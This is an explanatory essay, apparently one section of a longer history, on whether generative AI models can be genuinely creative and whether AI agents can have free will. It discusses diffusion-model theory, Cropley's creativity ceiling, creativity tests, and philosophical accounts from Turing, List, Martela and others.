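Trying things and keeping what works requires a standard for what counts as working, and people supplied that standard in every case above. DeepMind defined a win as +1 and a loss as −1. Swapping the two numbers would have made AlphaGo Zero very good at losing, and Samuel had noted much the same of his checkers program. The walking robot's designers measured its gait, and Ofria decided which programs to delete. The programs got around his intention only because his test did not measure it properly.

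Hassabis, whose company built AlphaGo, wrote in 2026 that true invention would require a system to create a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go, not just a new strategy. A program can generate rules for games and play them against itself, but it would also need a way to distinguish a deep game from a tedious one, which winning does not provide.

This part of the objection is about credit and agency more than results. AlphaGo may deserve credit for move 37, but the credit for choosing its goal belongs to the people who chose it. Lee Sedol did not invent Go or the idea of winning either, and he presumably owed much of his ambition to other people. But he could ask whether the game was still worth playing, and in 2019 he retired, saying that even if he became the best, there was something that could not be defeated. DeepMind had made the decision for AlphaGo to stop playing in public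 two years earlier.

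## 2022 to 2026: Whether generative models only recombine what people made

AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games because the rules of Go determine who wins. No rules determine which of two stories is better, so programs that write and draw learn mostly from work that people have made. These programs, known as generative models, reached a wide public in 2022 with the chatbot ChatGPT and image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Critics soon objected that generative models only recombine what people made.

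### How the models produce text and images

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in a huge collection of writing. To write, the model draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks improbable tokens. Developers usually train the model further by rewarding answers that people like or that pass some check, so its probabilities no longer simply reflect how often people write something.

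To train an image diffusion model, developers add noise to real images, and a neural network learns to estimate how to change each noisy image to get back to the original. To make a new image, the program starts with random noise and follows the network's estimates in many small steps. A written description can guide these steps.

The claim that a generative model "only recombines" what people made can mean that it copies. Models sometimes do, and people have got language models to repeat passages of *Harry Potter* word for word. The claim can also mean that the model mixes parts of different works, much as the first person to draw a mermaid combined a woman with a fish. Or it can mean that the model has learned how such works fit together and applies this to cases nobody has tried, as a composer who knows harmony can write a new chord progression. Every novel is a recombination of letters,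 so the objection depends on how large the parts are and what determines how they go together.

### How a diffusion model makes an image it was never shown

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) gives a detailed answer for one type of diffusion model. The paper starts from the puzzle that such a model could only output copies of its training images if it learned its task perfectly.

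The best possible estimate of where a noisy picture came from is a weighted mixture of all the training images. Each image's weight is proportional to

exp(−d² / 2v)

Here d is the distance between the noisy picture and a training image (scaled to match the noise level), and v is the variance of the noise. Suppose d² is 10 for image A and 12 for image B. When v is 0.5, A gets about 88% of the weight. When v has fallen to 0.1, A outweighs B by more than 22,000 to 1. The picture also moves towards the image with more weight, which increases that weight further, until the picture is an exact copy of A.

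Any originality must therefore come from failing to learn the task perfectly. Kamb and Ganguli identified two properties that cause this failure in convolutional networks, a common type of image network. One is locality, which means that the network calculates how to change each pixel from a small patch around it. The other is equivariance, which means that it applies the same calculation everywhere in the picture. Each patch then moves towards the training patch it most resembles, regardless of distant patches. One corner may come to match part of one training image, while another corner matches part of a different image, taken from a different position. Neighbouring patches have to be consistent where they overlap. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic.

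Their simplest example has only two training images, one all black and one all white. A perfect learner could produce only those two. A network that processes three-by-three-pixel patches can produce any pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. Stripes two pixels wide qualify because six of the nine pixels in each patch match the middle one, whereas only three match when the stripes are one pixel wide. The number of permitted patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

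Kamb and Ganguli turned this account into formulas that make images without any training, though they took the patch size from measurements of trained networks. Given the same starting noise, the formulas and trained networks produced nearly the same small pictures of digits, clothes, faces, and animals and vehicles. Median agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 to 0.96 for the best-matched network on each image collection. The formulas even predict trousers with three legs, because late in the process each patch is less than about five pixels wide, so a leg can form in one place without influence from legs forming elsewhere.

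These small networks, then, come close to literally mixing pieces of their training images. But many larger image generators also use attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of a picture affect each other. When Kamb and Ganguli tried their formulas on a network with attention, the agreement fell to 0.77, and the network often formed a recognisable object from the mosaic. They have no full theory of how it does this, and their account does not cover language models, but it does refute the argument that a program trained to reproduce examples can produce nothing else.

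### Cropley's ceiling

In November 2025 David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, published an argument that language models face a mathematical limit on creativity. Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, explains the reasoning. A creative product has to be both effective and original. A language model makes its text effective by choosing probable words. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" works well because it is probable, and for the same reason it surprises nobody. "Red wrench" would be surprising but makes no sense. If effectiveness is p and novelty is 1 − p, creativity is their product:

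p × (1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)²

A square is never negative, so the product is at most 0.25, when p is one half. Cropley places 0.25 at the boundary between amateur and professional creativity, and concludes that a language model will never do expert work.

The algebra is correct, so the argument depends on whether the probability of a word measures its effectiveness. One reason to doubt this is that the formula applies equally to human writing. If a language model assigns a probability to each word of a great novel, p × (1 − p) will not exceed 0.25 for those words either. Cropley thinks that people can combine high novelty with high effectiveness, so he must be judging their work by another standard. By that standard, a model's work might score above 0.25 too.

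The formula also fails for a whole work. If every word in a 1,000-word story had a probability of one half, the ideal value according to Cropley, the whole story would have a probability of (1/2)^1000, or about 1 in 10^301. By the formula, with that probability as p, the story would be almost perfectly novel and almost totally ineffective, and so would nearly every other story of its length, good or bad. Averaging the scores of the words avoids this result but ignores the plot, which can be original even if every word is ordinary. AlphaGo's move 37 is another counterexample. It was both unusual and effective, but it scores about 0.0001 with Google's figure of 1 in 10,000 as p.

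Two studies have compared the probability of words with what readers think of them. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to read short passages closely. Half came from *New Yorker* fiction and half from OLMo and OLMo-2, two language models whose training text is public, so the researchers could measure how rare each phrase was in that text. The writers counted a phrase as creative if it made sense, suited its context and was original. Rarer phrases were more likely to qualify, but the writers judged phrases in the rarest quarter not creative about 91% of the time. A quarter of the creative phrases were more predictable than average, including "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers".

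Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected people's ratings of 200 short stories, half of them by AI. Ratings for almost every quality fell slightly as the wording became less predictable. The strongest correlation, with effectiveness, was only −0.23. If Cropley's formula were right, effectiveness should have fallen much more and novelty should have risen sharply. Probable words may make a story a little easier to read, but they are a very weak guide to how good it is.

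Even if the argument worked, it would not establish a limit in principle. In a statement from the University of South Australia (2025), Cropley restricts the argument to "current design principles" and says a new architecture could reach expert level. Dolan adds that the analysis assumes a simple way of choosing each word and leaves out human editing.

It also leaves out selection. In Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?*, the chief executive James Lei describes creativity as "generation plus selection against a purpose". If one draft in 1,000 is excellent, a program that writes 3,000 drafts has a 95% chance of producing at least one excellent draft, but something has to pick it out. A proof checker can do this in mathematics, but AI judges are still poor at it in fiction. The language model that Tutone and colleagues used as a judge gave every AI story full marks for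 creativity, and its ratings of surprise in the human stories were unrelated to people's ratings.

### Research ideas before and after testing

Research ideas are a good test of whether apparent novelty has any value, because people can carry them out. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues ran a large blind comparison of AI and human ideas for research on language technology. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes their AI system, which searched the literature, produced 4,000 rough ideas for each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Expert reviewers judged its ideas more novel than those of human researchers.

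In the follow-up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the earlier study. The researchers chose a topic and received an idea at random, without learning whether it came from a person or from the system, which used Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a four-page paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers, also blind. These are the average scores out of 10, before and after the work:

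| | 19 human ideas: before | After | 24 AI ideas: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

All four scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones. The AI ideas' final scores were also lower, but with so few projects, those differences could be due to chance when each idea counts once. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas had looked better than they were, but not whether the human ideas were better.

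Even the novelty scores of the AI ideas fell by about a point, although Si and colleagues allowed no substantial changes to the proposed methods. Reviewers can see a paper's results and weak points, but they have to guess what a proposed experiment will find. The system had also picked its ideas from thousands based on their written descriptions, which may have favoured ideas that only sounded good. Models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024, have produced new results in mathematics, where a proof shows at once whether an idea works.

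### Tests of divergent thinking

Psychologists often measure divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. One quick test, the Divergent Association Task, asks for ten words that are as different from each other as possible. A computer estimates how similar each pair is from how people use the words in a large body of text. The score is

100 × (1 − average similarity of the pairs)

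"Rosemary" and "prickle", for example, add more to the score than "shoes" and "soccer".

In an early experiment, *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 outscored 96% of people. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger study that compared answers from 100,000 people with those from models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several models scored higher than the average person, but the top half of people had a higher average than any model.

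That second result is weaker evidence against the models than it sounds, because the researchers picked the top half of people by their scores on this same test and compared them with all of a model's answers. Picking the best half of a model's answers would raise its average too.

In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (2026), Zhuo, Tong and colleagues gave the test 700 times to each of 35 models from ten families, including Claude, DeepSeek and Kimi. The models ranged from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Models ten times larger scored about 1.5 points higher on average, but the gains shrank as models grew. The pattern was the same when the models wrote film plots. These results suggest that size alone may not keep improving the scores, but they provide little evidence about other changes, such as new training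 methods.

The test measures only part of creativity. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) points out that a test of novelty alone can mistake randomness for creativity, and proposes a version in which the ten words must also be relevant to a given cue. Results from other tests of divergent thinking also conflict, which *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) attributes mainly to differences in method. A review of the field by Huang, Liu and Yang, *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (2026), found that models beat the average person in most independent comparisons, by roughly 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations. In large samples, the best people still did better than the models.

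### Stories by models, amateurs and professionals

How well models write fiction depends on whom they are compared with. In a small extra study, Saakyan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.1 write five passages each, and professional writers judged the phrases as before. The odds that a phrase was creative were about half as high for either model as for the *New Yorker* authors. If one in ten of the authors' phrases were creative, about one in twenty of the models' would be. The sample was only ten passages, and the true odds ratio could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9.

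The human stories in the study by Tutone and colleagues came from the WritingPrompts collection rather than a leading magazine. Readers who did not know who had written each story rated the human ones 3.16 out of 5 for creativity on average and the AI ones 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI stories scored slightly higher on authenticity and detail.

These models therefore wrote about as well as people who write stories from online prompts, and worse than some of the best professionals. Cropley's ceiling would put them at roughly that level. But his argument holds only if they can never do better, and two measurements a year apart, with different judges and tasks, cannot show that.

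### Why the models' outputs resemble one another

A model can give the same good answer to everyone who asks. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' study, GPT-4-turbo included the word "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists, and GPT-4 included "microscope" in 70%. The most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of their lists. Neuroscience News describes the same pattern in other creativity tests, where a single AI answer often outscores the average person's but the models keep offering the same ideas. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) also examined how much the answers of 14 models vary, and Hanel concluded that without human direction AI "tends to circle around the familiar".

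Part of the contrast arises because researchers compare hundreds of answers from one model with single answers from thousands of people. Somebody who answered the same question 500 times, forgetting each answer before giving the next, might also repeat herself a good deal. A model starts every conversation with the same weights, so the same question produces the same probabilities.

The amount of repetition also depends on the model's settings. When Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature, it repeated fewer words and its average score rose, at its highest beating 72% of people. Telling it to choose words with varied origins also helped. But Neuroscience News reports that a high temperature soon produces gibberish.

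Sameness is a fault in a tool that millions of people use, because an idea that seems original to one person is not original if thousands of others receive it too. But it is a weak argument for a limit in principle, because it arises when many people put the same question to the same few systems, and different instructions already change the result.

### Whether a model can change the rules

Some critics accept that generative models combine and explore existing ideas, but deny that these models can achieve what Boden called transformational creativity, which changes the rules of a field. They argue that a model learns from existing work and so stays within existing styles. Some add that a model could not recognise a lucky accident as the start of something new.

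A little evidence supports their view. Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2025), in *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity*, asked 24 students and 24 models to invent words and metaphors, such as "fur missiles" for angry small dogs. The models scored slightly higher, 0.52 to 0.48. But in a short inspection of the answers, the researchers found that people were more inclined to break the rules of the language, while models tended to apply them. The students were not writing in their native language. The scores came from a tool that uses GPT-4, and AI judges may favour AI writing, as they did in the story experiment.

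The critics' reason does not establish their conclusion. Human innovators also learn from existing work, and, as Wiggins showed, a program can search among sets of rules if it has a standard for judging which ones are worth having. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (Ren, 2026) proposes such a standard for images, which should be unfamiliar to an observer at first but easy to learn after a brief look.

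Ren used one network to make images and another to judge them. The judge tries to reconstruct a new image, trains on it briefly and tries again. The reward is the drop in its error:

reward = error before − error after

In an example with invented numbers, an ordinary digit might go from 0.02 to 0.01, because it was already familiar. Random noise might go from 0.30 to 0.28, because it has no pattern to learn. An unfamiliar letter from another alphabet might go from 0.12 to 0.03, so it gets the largest reward. Ren had to add more terms to keep noisy images from getting too much reward.

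Ren used a diffusion model that had learned only handwritten digits and left its weights unchanged. Steered by the reward, it drew coherent shapes that looked like pen strokes but matched no digit. Merely pushing its images away from the known digits produced broken shapes with no structure. So a model can produce coherent images outside the range of its training data. These strange characters are still a much smaller novelty than a new school of painting, and Ren, who chose the reward, deserves some of the credit for them.

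The other experiments could hardly have detected transformational creativity, because they asked for a list, a story or a proposal and scored it soon afterwards. People usually take time to accept a new style. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) conclude that systems built on language models show creativity in their products, though not at its most sophisticated levels. They argue that the systems still lack important parts of creativity as a personal and social process.

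### Descartes's language test

Descartes proposed to tell machines from people by whether they could answer whatever anyone said to them. Language models now do this routinely. The preprint *'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* argues that they still fail the test as the linguist Noam Chomsky interprets it.

On this interpretation, ordinary human speech has no limit on what it can express, suits the situation and is not tied to any fixed stimulus. In 1959 Chomsky criticised the psychologist B. F. Skinner for explaining remarks as responses to things in the speaker's surroundings. People looking at the same painting may praise the colours, recall a holiday or say nothing. An observer can name the stimulus only after hearing what they say, so the stimulus does not explain the remark.

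A language model, by contrast, produces output only when it receives a prompt. In Chomsky's summary of Descartes, a machine may be "impelled" to act but cannot be "inclined" to. The preprint calls the ability to form new sentences by rule "productivity", and argues that newer models have only become more productive. Their answers suit the situation because developers shaped them to meet human needs.

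The preprint anticipates two objections. The first is that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, are not tied to prompts in this way. The preprint replies that somebody's request still starts them. It says the same of the agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, because people registered them and directed their posts. The second objection is that a random starting point would free a model from its prompt. The preprint correctly replies that a random start would not make what the model said appropriate.

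The interpretation sets a stricter test than the passage it rests on. Descartes asked whether a machine could reply to what people say, and a reply is always a response to something. A prompt also does much more to determine that a model will respond than what it will say. Countless stories would fit the prompt "Write a story", and nobody could predict from those three words which one will appear. Chomsky's criticism of Skinner applies here too, because we can infer very little about the response from the stimulus.

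Defenders of the argument can reply that a model's output still has a complete causal explanation in terms of its weights, the prompt and any random numbers. But human speech may have one too, and if that disqualifies a speaker, it would also disqualify people. The preprint accepts that science might someday explain ordinary speech, and says only that nobody has done so yet.

Developers also chose to make programs wait for a prompt, because customers want a program that answers when they ask. People never start from nothing, since their senses and bodies supply constant input. Engineers could give a program similar input from cameras and microphones and let it determine when to speak.

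In any case, the argument sets no limit on what the models can produce. The preprint acknowledges that an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it predicts more such results. It calls these systems productive but unfree, which is a claim about how they come to act.

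## 2023 to 2026: Whether AI agents can have free will

People who call language models productive but unfree often assume that a program cannot be free, but Turing thought the matter was less simple. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* he said that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, while a programmed computer's behaviour is completely determined. He saw two ways to reconcile these claims. Our feeling of free will may be an illusion, or we may really have free will although nothing in our behaviour reveals it, in which case even a perfect imitation of a person would be "a mere sham". He did not know how anybody could decide between the two.

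A machine that imitates a brain has to look as if it has free will. Turing suggested making its behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, whose atoms decay unpredictably. He added that this was unnecessary, because a deterministic machine can look random to anyone who doesn't know how it works. Proudfoot cites his example from 1948, a machine that uses the digits of π to make its choices. If it turned right at odd digits and left at even ones, the digits 3.14159 would send it right, right, left, right, right, right. An observer might take this for chance, although the digits of π fix every turn in advance.

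### Why chance does not make a choice free

As a schoolboy, Turing had hoped that physics would support free will. Proudfoot found that Turing borrowed a book by Arthur Eddington from the school library for nearly three months in total. Eddington argued that quantum physics had ended determinism and that a decision in the brain has no earlier physical cause. In an early unpublished essay, Turing likewise wrote that we have a will that can "determine the action of the atoms" in part of the brain, and that the rest of the body amplifies the effect. His later papers do not mention such a will, and in 1950 he declined to say that a computer with a random element has free will.

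An example shows why he was right to decline. Suppose a robot carrying a Geiger counter next to some radium finds a wallet. It returns the wallet if the counter clicks within the next second and keeps it otherwise. The robot really could have done either, but the click decided which, and the click had nothing to do with the wallet, its owner or anything the robot had learned. Eddington himself disliked putting the mind "at the mercy of impulses with no causal antecedents".

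So chance can make more than one outcome possible without giving anyone control over which one happens. The robot would have some control if its reasons influenced the outcome, but the more they determine it, the less the outcome depends on chance.

Proudfoot concludes that Turing thought of free will as he thought of intelligence, and did not think free will depended on chance. In 1948 he had called intelligence an "emotional" concept, meaning that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. Somebody who has worked out the rules of a chess-playing machine is less inclined to call it intelligent than somebody who hasn't.

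Philosophers call such concepts response-dependent. Their usual example is colour. A tomato is red because it looks red to normal observers in normal light, though none of its atoms is red. On this view, a machine would likewise have free will if it appeared to have it to normal observers in normal conditions, even if its behaviour were determined. Proudfoot's model for this observer is the teacher of Turing's learning machine, who doesn't know how it works inside and sees it do things nobody taught it.

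Turing never stated this theory of free will, and it has trouble with hidden operators. If someone secretly steered a robot by radio, the robot might look free to its teacher for years. The theory would have to exclude hidden operators from "normal conditions", and the obvious reason to exclude them is that the robot's choices come from somebody else. But then whether a choice is free depends on where it comes from as well as how it looks.

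### What theories of human free will imply for programs

For compatibilists, a free choice is one that comes from the agent's own reasons. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), the philosopher Christian List notes that judges treat a premeditated crime differently from harm caused while sleepwalking. The criminal, unlike the sleepwalker, acted on reasons and would have acted differently given different ones. Judges do not ask whether the laws of physics determined either act. This distinction does not depend on nerve cells, so compatibilism allows in principle for a program with free will. List cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists, though they need not think that any existing program has free will.

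Libertarians hold that a free choice must be undetermined, but the example of the robot with the Geiger counter shows that they also need something to make the choice the agent's own. The American philosopher Robert Kane looked for it in hard decisions. In his best-known example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone being attacked in an alley. She wants both to help and to get to the meeting, and Kane supposes that this conflict stirs up undetermined activity in her brain. Whatever she does, she does for reasons she already had, so he counts the decision as hers.

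A machine could have the same structure. A program might score two plans against its goals, find that each gets 50 points, and use random noise from a radium sample to select one. It would have had reasons for whichever plan it selected. The objection that the radium made the decision could also be raised about the undetermined activity in the businesswoman's brain. Kane's account therefore gives no clear reason to exclude machines, unless the agent must also feel the conflict.

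Other libertarians hold that the person as a whole causes the choice, not any event inside the person. They can consistently deny this power to computers, but they need to explain what gives it to people. If they say it is a soul, they face Turing's 1950 reply that God could give a soul to an elephant if He saw fit, and perhaps to a machine too. If they say it is a physical process, such as the one Penrose proposed, engineers might be able to build a device that uses it.

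Sceptics such as the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky think nobody has free will. If they are right, machines don't have it either, so free will gives people no advantage over machines.

None of these theories identifies a task at which a machine without free will must fail. A composer with libertarian free will could have written a different tune, but a deterministic machine can produce the same notes as the tune she did write. Listeners can't tell from the music whether its composer could have written something else.

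### Whether agency requires a living body

The neurogeneticist Kevin Mitchell, in his book *Free Agents* (2023), traces the origin of free will to living things. A bacterium, unlike a stone, must feed to stay in existence, so it has something like a reason to swim towards food. Evolution later produced animals that could remember, compare options and plan, and eventually people who could think about their own reasons. Mitchell believes that physics leaves the future partly open at the smallest scale, and that the organism as a whole, with its structure and history, settles much of what happens. On this view, choices need not be either the result of physical laws alone or a matter of luck.

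The biologist Keith Farnsworth had reached a similar view of robots in 2017. List quotes his conclusion that the main obstacle to their free will is "their lack of being a Kantian whole". A Kantian whole is a thing whose parts exist for and by means of each other, as an animal's organs do. A robot's parts are made in a factory and do not maintain one another.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, also hold that agency evolved because it helped organisms survive, but they describe it by what a system can do. They list seven capacities:

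1. representing its surroundings and its own state
2. having goals
3. estimating the value of possible actions
4. choosing between them
5. planning
6. learning when results differ from expectations
7. doing all this more or less independently

Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree, and credit a little of it to both sponge larvae and robot vacuum cleaners. A sponge larva has no real nervous system, but it can swim towards light and find a place on a reef to anchor itself. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn the layout of a room and start cleaning when the floor gets dusty. They deny agency to a grain of sand in a current, even if it follows the same path as the larva.

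Their list leaves out what Mitchell thinks is most important: the bacterium has something at stake. If the vacuum cleaner's battery runs down, it stops until somebody charges it, whereas a starving bacterium dies. This is a real difference between organisms and present machines, but it would be a limit in principle only if nobody could build a machine that had to keep itself going. One can imagine a robot that repaired itself and found its own energy. It is also unclear why a system would have to be mortal to compare two plans and pick the better one.

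### List's three conditions

List defines free will by three conditions, which an agent must meet together:

- **Intentional agency:** it acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

In List's account, free will does not require being unpredictable. List dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict that he will order a soft drink, but he still chooses it. He says the same of Martin Luther, who supposedly declared that he could "do no other" when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church. List argues that Luther could have given in, but only by abandoning his values.

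List argues that a determined program can still meet the second condition, because what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. Suppose a program comes to a fork in a mine. Its memory holds a counter that can stand at any number from 0 to 9, and it goes left if the number is even and right if it is odd. Given the program's exact internal state, only one direction is possible. But if we describe only its goals and beliefs, we say that it wants coal and thinks both tunnels may contain some. This description fits all ten positions of the counter, five of which lead left and five right, so at this level both directions are open. List holds that this is the right level for discussing choices. Descriptions of people's beliefs and desires also leave out the exact state of their nerve cells.

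A determinist can object that the other direction looks open only because the description leaves out the counter. List answers that the sciences of human behaviour treat choices as real at this level of description and would have to change completely if they stopped. But a tossed coin, as people normally describe it, also has two possible outcomes. Alternatives of this kind are easy to find, so the other two conditions have to explain why the program might be free when the coin is not.

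List explains causal control with the example of raising his arm to vote. He would not have raised it without the intention to vote yes, and he would still have raised it with that intention in slightly different circumstances. His intention therefore explains the movement better than a description of each nerve cell would. A program would have causal control in this sense if its actions changed reliably with its goals and its picture of the world, but not with irrelevant details of its internal state.

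List's test for whether something meets the conditions is whether explaining its behaviour well requires treating it as an agent that makes choices. A thermostat fails, because describing its switch explains its behaviour just as well as saying that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. List thinks a chess computer fails too, because we can describe it as a fixed function that turns each position into the next one. Explaining people's behaviour without referring to choices is hopelessly impractical, and he thinks the same may be true of a sufficiently complex AI system.

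The chess computer is a doubtful example. No spectator could have used Deep Blue's function to predict its moves, and the easiest way to predict them was to assume that it wanted to win. List concedes in a footnote that if the function has to refer to the computer's objective, he may not have removed choice from the explanation. A language model is also a fixed function, which turns text into probabilities for the next token, and it seems to differ from the chess computer only in degree.

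The test also depends partly on how good our explanations are. If researchers found a simple account of how a language model works, the model might fail a test it had previously passed, even though it hadn't changed. List can reply that he treats the need for such explanations as evidence of free will, not as what free will consists of, so the new account would show that people had been wrong about the model. But then any current verdict on a language model is provisional, because nobody yet has a full account of how one works.

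### Martela's case for Voyager

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychologist at Aalto University in Finland, argues in *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025) that existing programs meet the three conditions. He calls this functional free will. It does not depend on whether physics determines the programs' behaviour, and it does not imply that they are conscious.

One of his examples is Voyager, an agent that researchers built in 2023 to play Minecraft, a video game in which players explore a world, collect materials and make tools. The language model GPT-4 proposes a task that suits Voyager's items and location, then writes a short program to carry it out. Voyager runs the program in the game, and GPT-4 uses the results to correct any mistakes. When the program works, Voyager stores it as a skill for later use.

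Suppose Voyager has a wooden pickaxe and is standing near a river and some exposed stone. It sets itself the task of making a stone pickaxe, looks for stone, and rewrites its code when the first attempt fails. We explain this kind of behaviour by goals and beliefs, so it is good evidence of intentional agency in List's sense. Voyager could also have gone fishing, so it had an alternative. If it had set itself the task of catching a fish, it would have gone to the river instead, so its goal made the difference to what it did.

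Martela's other example was a fictional killer drone, the "Spitenik", with the cognitive functions of present-day drones, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*. He thinks both agents meet all three conditions, and that we have to assume such agents have free will to understand and predict them.

The case that Voyager has goals and control over its actions is fairly strong, because it keeps pursuing a task after its first attempt fails. It is less clear that we need the concept of free will to predict what it does. An engineer could predict much of its behavior by describing its task, its possible actions and how it corrects errors, without calling it free. Martela and List would answer that this description already contains everything they mean by free will. If so, their critics may accept their account of how Voyager works and object only to the term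 "free will".

Martela's claim in his abstract that such agents create goals for themselves needs qualifying. Voyager chose to make the pickaxe, but its designers had told it to discover as many different things as possible. Samuel, who denied that machines have a will, would have called making the pickaxe a subsidiary intention. Chai and Railton note that people still set most of the final goals of AI systems, while the systems work out the steps towards them. They add that the idea of agency does not require this arrangement, since people and animals form and change their own final goals.

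### Critics who ask for more

Some critics doubt that language models are agents. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Maud van Lier wants AI researchers to reserve the word "agent" for systems that act autonomously and can have things be "up to" them. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that we should see a machine's actions as part of a collaboration in which people start, supervise and manage what it does. List replies that a system may have free will only while it is active, much as a hibernating animal's agency is dormant. He also imagines a drone that patrols a coast for months and responds to threats nobody had described to it.

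*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a reply to List from two philosophers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, argues that he fails to distinguish functional autonomy, which machines may have, from robust free will, which can make someone responsible for what they do. Robust free will requires the capacity to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values. The paper holds that this presupposes conscious experience and what the philosopher P. F. Strawson called reactive attitudes, such as gratitude and resentment. It concludes that no present AI system has robust free will, and warns that companies could escape blame for harm by pointing to the free will of their products.

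The last worry is reasonable, but it doesn't count against List's definition. List and Martela both say that free will is not enough for moral responsibility, and List says that responsibility also requires the capacity for moral thought. A company can be at fault for releasing a dangerous agent whether or not the agent is free, just as the owner of a dangerous dog can be at fault for what the dog does.

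The condition about ultimate goals is a more serious challenge, because Voyager has no obvious way to decide that discovering things is not worth doing. It is easy to imagine a program that could rewrite its final goal, but it would need some standard for preferring the new goal to the old one, which raises the question of where that standard came from. The same question arises for people. A banker who gives up making money to become a nurse does so because she values something else more, and she did not choose all her values from nothing either.

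It is also unclear why revising a goal should require consciousness. List considers the two separate. He says that a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing, could meet all three of his conditions. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, among others, disagrees and ties free will closely to consciousness. But Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, treats free will as a spectrum that includes some artificial systems, and questions whether even moral responsibility needs consciousness. If zombies are possible, then requiring consciousness for free will gives no reason to think an unconscious machine would perform worse at anything, because a zombie performs exactly as well as a person.

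Surveys suggest that most people side with the critics. List cites a 2024 survey by Aníbal Astobiza and summarises it as finding that people broadly do not think AI systems have free will. The paper from Tehran relies partly on work by the philosopher Eddy Nahmias. In studies published in 2020, he and two colleagues had people read descriptions of humanoid robots and rate the robots' abilities. People's willingness to credit a robot with free will correlated more with whether they thought it could feel emotions than with how well they thought it could reason. Nahmias suggested that we may expect a free agent to care about what it chooses.

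These findings are about what people mean by free will, not whether a robot has it. They would be more relevant to that question if Turing, as Proudfoot reads him, were right that a machine is free if it appears free to normal observers. Even then, the participants only read about imaginary robots, whereas Turing's observer was a teacher who had spent a long time with the machine. People who work with an agent every day might respond differently.

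### Whether creating something requires agency

Free will enters the debate about creativity through examples of accidents. The philosopher Berys Gaut imagines somebody who accidentally knocks paints onto a canvas and makes a beautiful, original picture. Nobody would call this person creative, so Gaut and many others conclude that creativity requires agency. Some add that this requirement excludes AI.

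In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, Lindsay Brainard argues that creativity also requires curiosity. She compares two carpenters who each build a beautiful doll's house. One follows a plan from a library book exactly, while the other starts with a vague idea, tries things out and wants to see what she can make. Brainard considers only the second carpenter creative, because she wants to find something out and is doing so.

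In 2023 Brainard asked ChatGPT for a sonnet about cheese and got a funny one. A poem normally tells us something about what the poet cares about, but she did not think this one showed that ChatGPT had a sense of humour or loved cheese. It had written about cheese only because she told it to. She concluded that "AI can create, but it cannot be creative". She meant the models of that year, and accepted that nothing obviously rules out an artificial system that does what a brain does.

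Some of her evidence is now out of date. She noted that GPT-4 could not work through steps privately and criticise them before it answered, which newer models do routinely. She also quoted ChatGPT's statement that it had no preferences. Developers train models in how to talk about themselves, so such statements are poor evidence of whether they have preferences.

Brainard's point about curiosity has held up better. Programs can seek information. Voyager looks for things it has not yet found, and Ren's image-making system is rewarded for pictures that teach an observer something. Brainard answers that, unlike the second carpenter, a model does not care about anything it learns. Nahmias's participants seem to have thought that a free robot would need to care in this way too.

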